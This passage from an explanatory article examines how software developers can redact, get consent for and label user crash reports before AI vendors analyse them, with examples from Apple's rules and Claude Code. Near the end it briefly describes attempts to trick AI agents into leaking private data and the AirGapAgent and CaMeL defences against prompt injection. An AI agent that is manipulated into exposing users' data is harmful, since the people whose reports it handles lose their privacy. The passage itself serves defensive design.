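The main drawback is cost. A small model may run on a laptop but miss difficult bugs, while the most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware and someone to maintain it. A developer that gets ten crash reports a week may find that expense hard to justify. It could instead use a small local model to redact reports and an outside model to diagnose them, since finding names is much easier than finding bugs.

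Running the model locally gives the developer one fewer recipient and one fewer copy to account for, but it doesn't make the developer's own use of the data lawful. The developer still has no clear exception for using health data about Ben and can't keep Ana's report indefinitely.

### How well redaction works on logs

A detector's recall is the share of sensitive details it finds, and its precision is the share of flagged details that are sensitive. Low recall exposes people's sensitive details, while low precision removes harmless details that an engineer may need.

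*SDLog* (2025) compared pattern matching with a trained detector on 32,000 labelled log lines from different software systems. The detector, based on CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, outperformed the best patterns. After further training on 100 examples from the system whose logs it had to search, it found 99.5% of the sensitive details. Its F1 score, which combines this recall rate with precision, was 98.4%, which implies that about 97% of the details it flagged were sensitive.

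This is a strong result, but a developer would have to label its own examples to have a chance of matching it. The sensitive details also included IP addresses, user identifiers and system paths, which tend to follow recurring formats in a log. Ana can type anything in a note, so the detector's recall could be much lower on details like Ben's appointment.

Precision also depends on how rare sensitive lines are. In the Android study by Chen and colleagues, roughly 1 log line in 1,100 contained a detail the researchers had planted. Suppose a detector finds every such line but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 11 harmless lines for every real leak, so its precision would be about 8%. Hiding 1% of a log may be acceptable, but not if the detector flags a value for being unusual and that value caused the crash.

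Asking a general language model to anonymise data is less reliable. *Cluster-guided LLM-Based Anonymization of Software Analytics Data* (2025) tested this on records of code changes that researchers use to predict bugs. The two models kept the data in a usable format but changed so little that they fell short of the 65% privacy score that older methods typically reach. They did better when the researchers gave them statistical guidance on what to change and by how much. Records of code changes differ a lot from crash logs, but the poorly anonymised output looked fine, and an engineer who asks a chatbot to clean a report could easily be misled in the same way.

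The speed of removal also matters. *SDLog* mentions large systems that produce 120 to 200 million log lines an hour. Even at a thousandth of a second per line, processing 120 million lines an hour would keep 33 processors busy full-time, and a large language model usually takes much longer per line. Developers can sensibly run simple patterns on everything and use the language model only on reports about to leave their servers.

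### What a small miss rate adds up to

A detector with 95% recall can leave identifiers in more than 5% of reports, because a report usually contains more than one. If each report contains three, and missing one doesn't affect the detector's chance of missing another, it finds all three in about 86% of reports (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) and leaves at least one in the other 14%. With 99% recall, it leaves at least one in about 3%.

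In general, the share of reports with at least one missed identifier is 1 − *r*ⁿ, where *r* is the recall and *n* is the number of identifiers in each report.

| Recall | 3 identifiers per report | 10 identifiers | 20 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| **99%** | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| **99.5%** | 1.5% | 5% | 10% |

If a developer sends 10,000 reports a month with three identifiers each, a detector that finds 95% of identifiers would miss at least one in about 1,430 reports, and a detector that finds 99% would do so in about 300. Removing unneeded fields may help more than improving the detector. With the 99% detector, reducing the number of identifiers per report from 20 to three lowers the share of reports that leak at least one from 18% to 3%.

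Software can remove every copy of a name once a detector finds one, but a detector that misses an unusual name in one line will probably miss it in the next. It is therefore too optimistic to assume that misses are independent. If they were, a detector with 95% recall would miss all three copies of a name in only 1 report in 8,000. If it always misses either all three copies or none, the name survives in 1 report in 20, which is 400 times as often.

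Repeated misses reduce the share of reports with any leak from 14% to 5% in this example, but the leaks then keep exposing the same people. Someone with a name that was rare in the detector's training data could be exposed in every report they send, while the developer sees an average recall of 95% and thinks the system is working. The developer should test the detector on names from all the countries where it has users.

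### When the detail is the bug

The best objection to redaction is that it may remove the detail that caused the crash. If the developer had replaced Ana's note with "[REMOVED]", the emoji would have gone too. Redacting file paths causes the same problem, because some programs crash when a username contains an accent or a space. If `C:\Users\Zoë` is changed to `C:\Users\USER_1`, the path no longer shows what went wrong.

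The evidence on how much redaction reduces the usefulness of data is mixed. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally did worse on anonymised input. Replacing each detail with a distinct substitute worked better than deleting details or making them vaguer, which supports using consistent placeholders. Performance fell most for the most capable models tested, including Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini. *Redakto* (2026), which presents a redaction tool from the Berlin University of Applied Sciences, found that redacted legal and medical texts were about as useful as the originals.

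The results probably differ because the tasks differ. A model has to tell people apart to answer a question about who did what, but it may not need to do so to identify the type of document. Neither study tested whether a model could find a bug. Most bugs don't depend on anybody's name, so removing identifying details may do little harm to debugging on average, but a model can't find the cause of a bug when the cause is one of the details removed.

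A developer can reduce that loss by recording properties of the details it removes. The label for Ana's note records its length and that it contains an emoji. A label for Zoë's username could show that it has three letters, one of them accented. Too much detail can identify a person, especially one with a rare name, so the developer should include only properties that often cause faults.

For the remaining cases, the developer can redact first and release more on request, as with the agent that starts from the stack trace. For example, the AI might request the characters in a note that failed to save. An engineer then checks the original on the developer's own server and releases the emoji but not the words around it. If the redacted report is enough for nine crashes in ten, the engineer has to check the original for only one in ten.

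Releasing details only on request takes longer than sending everything at once, and an engineer in a hurry may release the whole log. The developer could limit each release to a single value and record it, so that a series of small requests doesn't add up to the original report unnoticed.

The AI may also fail to notice that it needs more information. In the anonymisation study, telling models that their input had been anonymised brought no discernible benefit, so a developer shouldn't count on a model to recognise that a placeholder is hiding the cause. The model might confidently name the wrong cause. The developer can catch this by testing the proposed fix on its own computers against Ana's original report, provided it has kept the report. If the app still crashes, the engineer can look at what the redaction removed.

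## How can a developer ask for permission and keep to it?

Redaction limits what an AI vendor can learn about Ana, but she should still know that a vendor receives her report. Some uses also need her permission. The developer can change its privacy notice, mention AI analysis in the crash dialog, or let her choose separately whether her report can be used to fix the fault and whether it can be reused later. If the developer sells to businesses, it can leave the decision to each customer's administrator.

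The table compares these designs for Uses A (finding the cause of one crash), B (sorting all reports by cause), C (keeping reports as test cases for the developer's own AI tool) and D (the vendor training a general model).

| Design | Uses it can support | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed privacy notice** | A, and usually B if the developer relies on legitimate interests | Hardly anyone rereads a notice, and people who sent reports earlier never saw the new wording |
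| **One prompt that names AI analysis** | A and B | People who object to AI can't report a crash at all |
| **Separate choices for repair and reuse** | A and B for everyone who sends a report; C for those who agree | Few people may agree, and the developer has to remember who did |
| **Administrator's setting** | A and B; C if the contract and the customer's own duties allow it | One person decides for all the staff, who may never hear about it |

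None of them is a good way to get permission for Use D. A prompt could ask for it, but Ana would have to understand what an AI company might do with her report over many years, and she couldn't agree for anyone else mentioned in it. A developer would do better to rule out Use D in its contract with the vendor.

Fixing the single prompt with a "Send without AI analysis" button is harder than it looks. To offer the button honestly, the developer has to keep reports sent with it away from every AI, including the one that groups errors in Sentry.

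When an administrator turns on the AI features in Memfault, a device-monitoring service, it can send logs, traces and other data to Anthropic, according to Memfault's *AI Features*. Memfault describes the data as anonymous but makes customers responsible for keeping personal data out of their logs, so the data is anonymous only if they do so. With Qlty, a code-analysis service, a business customer must first enable AI explanations, and a user must then click "Explain This Issue" before Qlty sends OpenAI the code snippet and its full file path. A help desk could require the same two steps for crash reports, so that an administrator's decision doesn't automatically release every report.

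### Apple's rule on third-party AI

Apple revised its *App Review Guidelines* in November 2025. Guideline 5.1.2(i) now requires developers to disclose any sharing of personal data with outside companies, expressly including "third-party AI", and to "obtain explicit permission before doing so". *Apple updates App Store rules on data use* (Sifaoui, 2025) records the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms.

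Apple's rule is stricter than the GDPR for Use A. Under the GDPR, a developer doesn't have to ask Ana again before adding an AI vendor that works on the developer's instructions. Apple makes no exception for such vendors, and it can remove an app from sale without showing that the developer broke the law.

Under Apple's guideline 5.1.2(ii), "Data collected for one purpose may not be repurposed without further consent" unless the law explicitly permits it, so a developer would normally have to ask before Use C. Apple may prohibit Use D even if the user consents. It allows developers to share app data with third parties only to improve the app or serve advertising, and a vendor that trains a general model is improving its own product.

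Ana's Windows app isn't subject to these rules, but an iPhone version would be. In the EU and Japan, the privacy rules also cover iPhone apps that people install from other marketplaces.

Some developers have found the rule hard to satisfy. One who posted *Guidelines 5.1.1(i) Help Needed* on Apple's forum had submitted an app "what seems like a dozen times". The rejection notice quoted there is quite clear that the developer must disclose what data the app will send, specify who will receive it, get the user's permission before sending it, and describe the collection and uses in the privacy policy. In another post, *iOS App Review*, a developer complained that the reviewer wouldn't say exactly what they expected to see.

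The rule is also easier to enforce for some ways of sharing data than others. A reviewer can test whether an app asks permission before it contacts an AI vendor, but can't see an engineer paste a report into a chat window later, although the guideline covers that too.

### Feedback that Claude Code drafts

In late August 2026, Anthropic added a feature to its coding agent, Claude Code, for reporting the agent's own failures. The agent writes the report, and the user decides whether to send it.

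According to Anthropic, Claude drafts a report when a tool keeps failing, when it can't help with a request, when it or the user notices a mistake, or when the user asks for one. The draft stays on the user's computer until the user sends it. A card shows the draft's title, and the user can press 1 to review it, 2 twice to send it as written, or 0 to dismiss it. Unsent drafts expire within 30 days.

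In the review screen, the user can edit the report's title, area and details. The screen also has a "Send transcript" setting, which defaults to "yes" if the session transcript is still available. A user who sends the report straight from the card never sends the transcript.

As a result, someone who opens the draft to check it sends Anthropic the whole conversation unless they change the setting, while someone who sends it unread shares only the short report. A preview should help people send less. The default "yes" also works much like a pre-ticked box, which the GDPR doesn't accept as consent, though the user can at least see the setting when pressing Send.

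The feature drew complaints in December. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Code Spends Your Tokens Writing Bug Reports About Itself*, describes a developer's objection that the drafts use up tokens, the units of text that users pay for. Each draft costs less than a cent, and Faisal considers the transcript setting a more serious problem. He also mentions a GitHub complaint from September that pressing a single number key could send a draft, when people also used those keys to answer Claude's numbered questions. Sending one now takes two presses. Sharma, in *Claude Code verbraucht Tokens der Nutzer für eigene Fehlerberichte*, also reports privacy concerns about the sending process but notes that Anthropic receives nothing without the user's agreement.

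Suppose an engineer at the developer of Ana's app uses Claude Code to investigate her crash, and Claude makes a mistake and drafts a feedback report about it. The transcript may contain Ana's log lines. If the engineer opens the draft, corrects a sentence and sends it, those lines go to Anthropic as feedback. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a five-year storage period for transcripts that users send with the `/feedback` command, and Anthropic applies the same period to drafted reports. An administrator can turn drafting off for all the developer's staff, and probably should if the staff use Claude Code on customers' reports. Claude Code does not offer drafting to organisations with zero data retention.

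Claude Code gives a better example of asking for permission separately. After asking the user to rate a session, it may ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. The user can answer "Yes", "No" or "Don't ask again", and only "Yes" uploads the transcript. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months and doesn't train models on them. It removes text that matches known API key and token patterns but uploads source code and file contents as they are, so an engineer working on Ana's crash should still answer "No".

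### Do people read these prompts?

Most users don't read the terms they agree to. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

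A short dialog works better than a long policy, but by less than one might hope. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen while installing an app. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell varied a consent dialog that they showed to more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Even these users, who had gone out of their way to protect their privacy, agreed more readily when the dialog looked like a software licence, presumably because they were used to clicking "accept" on licences.

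The way a choice is set up also affects how many people agree. Christine Utz and colleagues tested cookie notices on a German website for *(Un)informed Consent* (2019). They estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies if they had to select each purpose themselves. More people agreed when they could only accept or decline everything.

None of these studies tested a crash dialog. Someone whose app has just crashed has a reason to cooperate, so more than one in a thousand might agree to Use C. But a developer that leaves the box unticked by default will probably get a small and unrepresentative set of test cases, and may find invented test cases more useful.

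The evidence supports a serious objection to asking for permission. Each extra prompt makes people less likely to read the next one, and if Ana clicks without thinking, the developer has an excuse even though she had no control over the decision. On this view, the developer should make the safe choice for her without asking.

That is a good reason not to ask about Use D, and not to ask about Use C after every crash. It is a weaker reason not to ask about Use A, because the app already has to show Ana a dialog before it sends the report, and mentioning the AI vendor adds only a sentence or two. The text is useful even if Ana ignores it, because some users will read it and a regulator or journalist can hold the developer to it. The developer's own engineers also need to know what the company promised.

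### A prompt for Ana's app

Suppose the developer is Tarn Software and its AI vendor is Orrin, both invented. Tarn has changed the app so that reports contain only listed fields. Its dialog could read:

> **Notes closed unexpectedly. Send a report to Tarn Software?**
>
> We'll use it to find the cause of this crash and compare it with similar crashes. Orrin, an AI company, will analyse it on our instructions. Orrin won't train its models on it and will delete it within 30 days. We'll delete it within 90 days.
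>
> The report contains the error, the app's version and your laptop model. It leaves out your name, your e-mail address and the text of your notes. **View report**
>
> ☐ Also keep this report for up to a year to test our own AI debugging tool (optional)
>
> **Don't send**   **Send**
>
> You can withdraw your permission and delete the report at any time under Help > Sent reports.

This takes about half a minute to read. One click covers Uses A and B because both help to fix crashes, while Use C requires Ana to tick a box herself. If she leaves it empty, the app should record that and not show the box again for a while.

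The GDPR wouldn't require Tarn to name Orrin in a consent request, but Apple's reviewers ask developers to specify the recipient. Ana would also learn little from "an AI company" alone. Tarn has to update the text if it changes vendors.

"View report" must open the exact data that the app will send, because a summary could leave out the line Ana would object to. The list under "Sent reports" can work without her e-mail address if the app saves a random number for each report on her laptop. She would lose the list if she reinstalled the app, so Tarn should also let her copy each number.

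The wording of the dialog is accurate only if the system does what it describes. Tarn can't say that a report leaves out the text of her notes if a programmer can add that text to an error message next month. Someone has to check the dialog against real reports before each release.

### A purpose label on each report

Six months later, an engineer at Tarn who needs test cases won't remember which box Ana ticked. The database has to.

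*Hippocratic Databases* (2002), by Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues at IBM, proposed a database that stores each record with the purposes the person agreed to. Every query must include a purpose, and the database returns only records that may be used for that purpose. It also deletes data once those purposes no longer require it. In the paper's example, an online bookseller needs a customer's address to deliver a book but not to recommend one.

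In *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (2005), Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li arranged purposes in a tree, so that permission for "repair" would include "diagnose" and "group" beneath it. A person could also prohibit a purpose, and a prohibition would override any permission. The tree saves work, but the developer has to design it sensibly. If a purpose as vague as "improve our products" sits at the top, permission for it covers everything below.

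Ana's record could look like this if she clicked Send and left the box empty:

```
report         7f3a-2291
collected      2026-12-01
prompt         crash dialog, version 4
allowed        diagnose, group
refused        test_set
recipients     Orrin
delete_by      2027-03-01
sent_to        Orrin, 2026-12-01, delete by 2026-12-31
```

Before any AI call, Tarn's software applies one rule:

```
block the call if
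    the purpose is not in "allowed", or
    the recipient is not in "recipients", or
    today is later than "delete_by"
```

An engineer building a test set requests the report with the purpose `test_set`. The software blocks the request because that purpose isn't in "allowed", even if the AI would run on Tarn's own servers. It would also block `train_vendor_model`, which Ana never saw and so never refused. Listing what is allowed protects her against uses that nobody had thought of when she sent the report.

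An engineer building a test set could enter `diagnose` as the purpose. Tarn can make this harder by attaching purposes to accounts instead of letting people type them. The account that runs tests can only request reports for `test_set`, while the debugging agent can only request them for `diagnose` and has to cite an open ticket. An engineer could still open a false ticket, but would have to do so deliberately.

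The check also has to be impossible to bypass. Splunk, which sells log analysis software, describes an AI assistant that must send all data bound for an outside vendor through a single piece of code that cleans it. The programming language enforces this when engineers build the software, so it doesn't depend on a policy that runs later. By default, the vendor's model receives only the number of rows a search returned and the time it took. An administrator can choose to add summaries, such as the most common values in each column, but not the raw rows. Those values could still include a name, so this setting needs a separate decision.

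### Making the label follow the data

A label in a database protects the original report but not a log line that an agent has copied into a search query, a ticket or its memory.

Software engineers faced a version of this problem before AI agents. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Shayak Sen and colleagues, 2014) describes a system for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The system traced how data moved through the code and checked the results against written rules on which data each program could use and for what purpose. Files derived from users' data could therefore fall under the same rules as the original data.

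An agent is harder to trace because it decides what to do as it goes. One solution is to restrict what it sees at the start. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate model to pick out the data a task needs, and gives the agent only that. When another party tried to trick the agents into revealing more, an ordinary agent protected 45% of the private data, while the restricted one protected 97%.

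*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that tracks the data instead. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and ordinary software checks these records before every tool call. If an agent tried to upload Ana's log to a free decoding website, the software could block the upload whatever the model had decided. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, against 84% for an agent without the protection, which seems a small loss for a company that handles other people's reports.

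CaMeL is designed to stop attackers, so its labels record where data came from and who may read it. Tarn would have to add the purpose to those labels. It would also have to label its data, and free text is the difficult part. The AEPD includes cataloguing unstructured sources among its measures for organisations that use agents.

Any label on the data is lost when an engineer copies the text from the screen into a private chat account. The best defence is to give engineers an approved AI tool that is just as quick to use.

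### Expiry and withdrawal

The "delete_by" date only matters if a program checks it every day and deletes the reports that have expired. Crash-reporting services can do part of this. BugSplat's *Crash Expiry* describes a setting that limits how long the service keeps a customer's crash data. A single limit works for Tarn as long as every report has the same deadline. Once some users have agreed to a year for Use C, Tarn needs a date for each report or a separate store for the test cases.

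If Ana deletes her report from the list in the app, Tarn's software should first empty the "allowed" field, so that no new AI call can start during the deletion. It then uses "sent_to" to find every company that holds a copy and asks each one to delete it. Finally, it deletes the report, along with any test cases or agent memories that contain her data. Tarn can keep a short entry with the report's number and the date, to prove that it did what she asked.

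Some vendors may have no way to delete a single request early. If Orrin deletes everything after 30 days, Tarn should tell Ana the date her report will be deleted instead of claiming that it already has been. BugSplat lets customers permanently delete a particular user, e-mail address or IP address from all their crash reports. That helps with older reports, but it doesn't work for a report that contains none of these, which is another reason to give each report a number.

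A user can withdraw permission for one use without deleting the whole report. Ana might be happy for Tarn to fix her crash but regret ticking the box for Use C. The app should let her undo that choice separately. When she does, the software changes `test_set` to "refused" and removes the report from the test set.

### Reports from before the developer used AI

A developer that starts using AI today may have thousands of older reports from people who never saw a prompt that mentioned AI, and an agent could search all of those reports in an afternoon.

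For Use A, the developer has to look at what it told people then and whether it still needs the report now.

| Old report | What to do |
|---|---|
| The crash is still unsolved, the old notice covered outside companies that help fix faults, and the vendor works only on instructions | Forward the technical parts and add the vendor to the notice |
| The crash is unsolved, but the old notice described only hosting companies or other unrelated suppliers | Give notice first, directly if there is an address, and leave time to object |
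| The report came through a business customer | Forward it only if the contract allows it and the customer has authorised the vendor |
| The developer promised not to share reports, or not to use AI on them | Leave it out unless the sender agrees |
| The log may quote notes, messages or health details | Leave out the log, even if the stack trace can go |
| The developer has fixed the crash | Leave it out, and delete it unless there is another good reason to keep it |
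| Nobody knows which notice applied | Leave it out |

A promise not to share users' data can prevent a developer from forwarding it to an AI vendor. BugSplat's *Privacy Policy* says that, apart from listed exceptions, the company never gives end users' data to anyone but the developer it works for. A developer that made a similar promise about its own suppliers would break it by sending an old report to an AI vendor, even to fix a bug.

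A small hobby project shows how to avoid this. phostwood's *Privacy Policy*, which covers a tool for analysing crash logs from the video game Skyrim, promises never to send the logs to an AI service and explains that any later AI feature would be optional and clearly labelled. The tool runs entirely in the user's browser, so its makers would have no old logs to forward if they added such a feature.

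Use B is close enough to the original purpose for many old reports, but developers may be tempted to send the whole archive when they could group the reports by stack trace on their own servers. In the UK, a developer that relied on consent may have to ask again even for Use B.

Old reports shouldn't go into Use C or D without a new agreement from the people who sent them. The developer can e-mail those who left an address, but it can't treat silence as a yes, and most people won't answer a message about a crash they had two years ago.

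The developer can apply the same rule to the archive by labeling each old report according to the notice in force on the day it arrived, and leaving "allowed" empty where it can't tell. This may block most of the archive, but the loss is usually small because old reports describe old versions of the app. If a fault still matters, people running the current version will soon report it through the new prompt.
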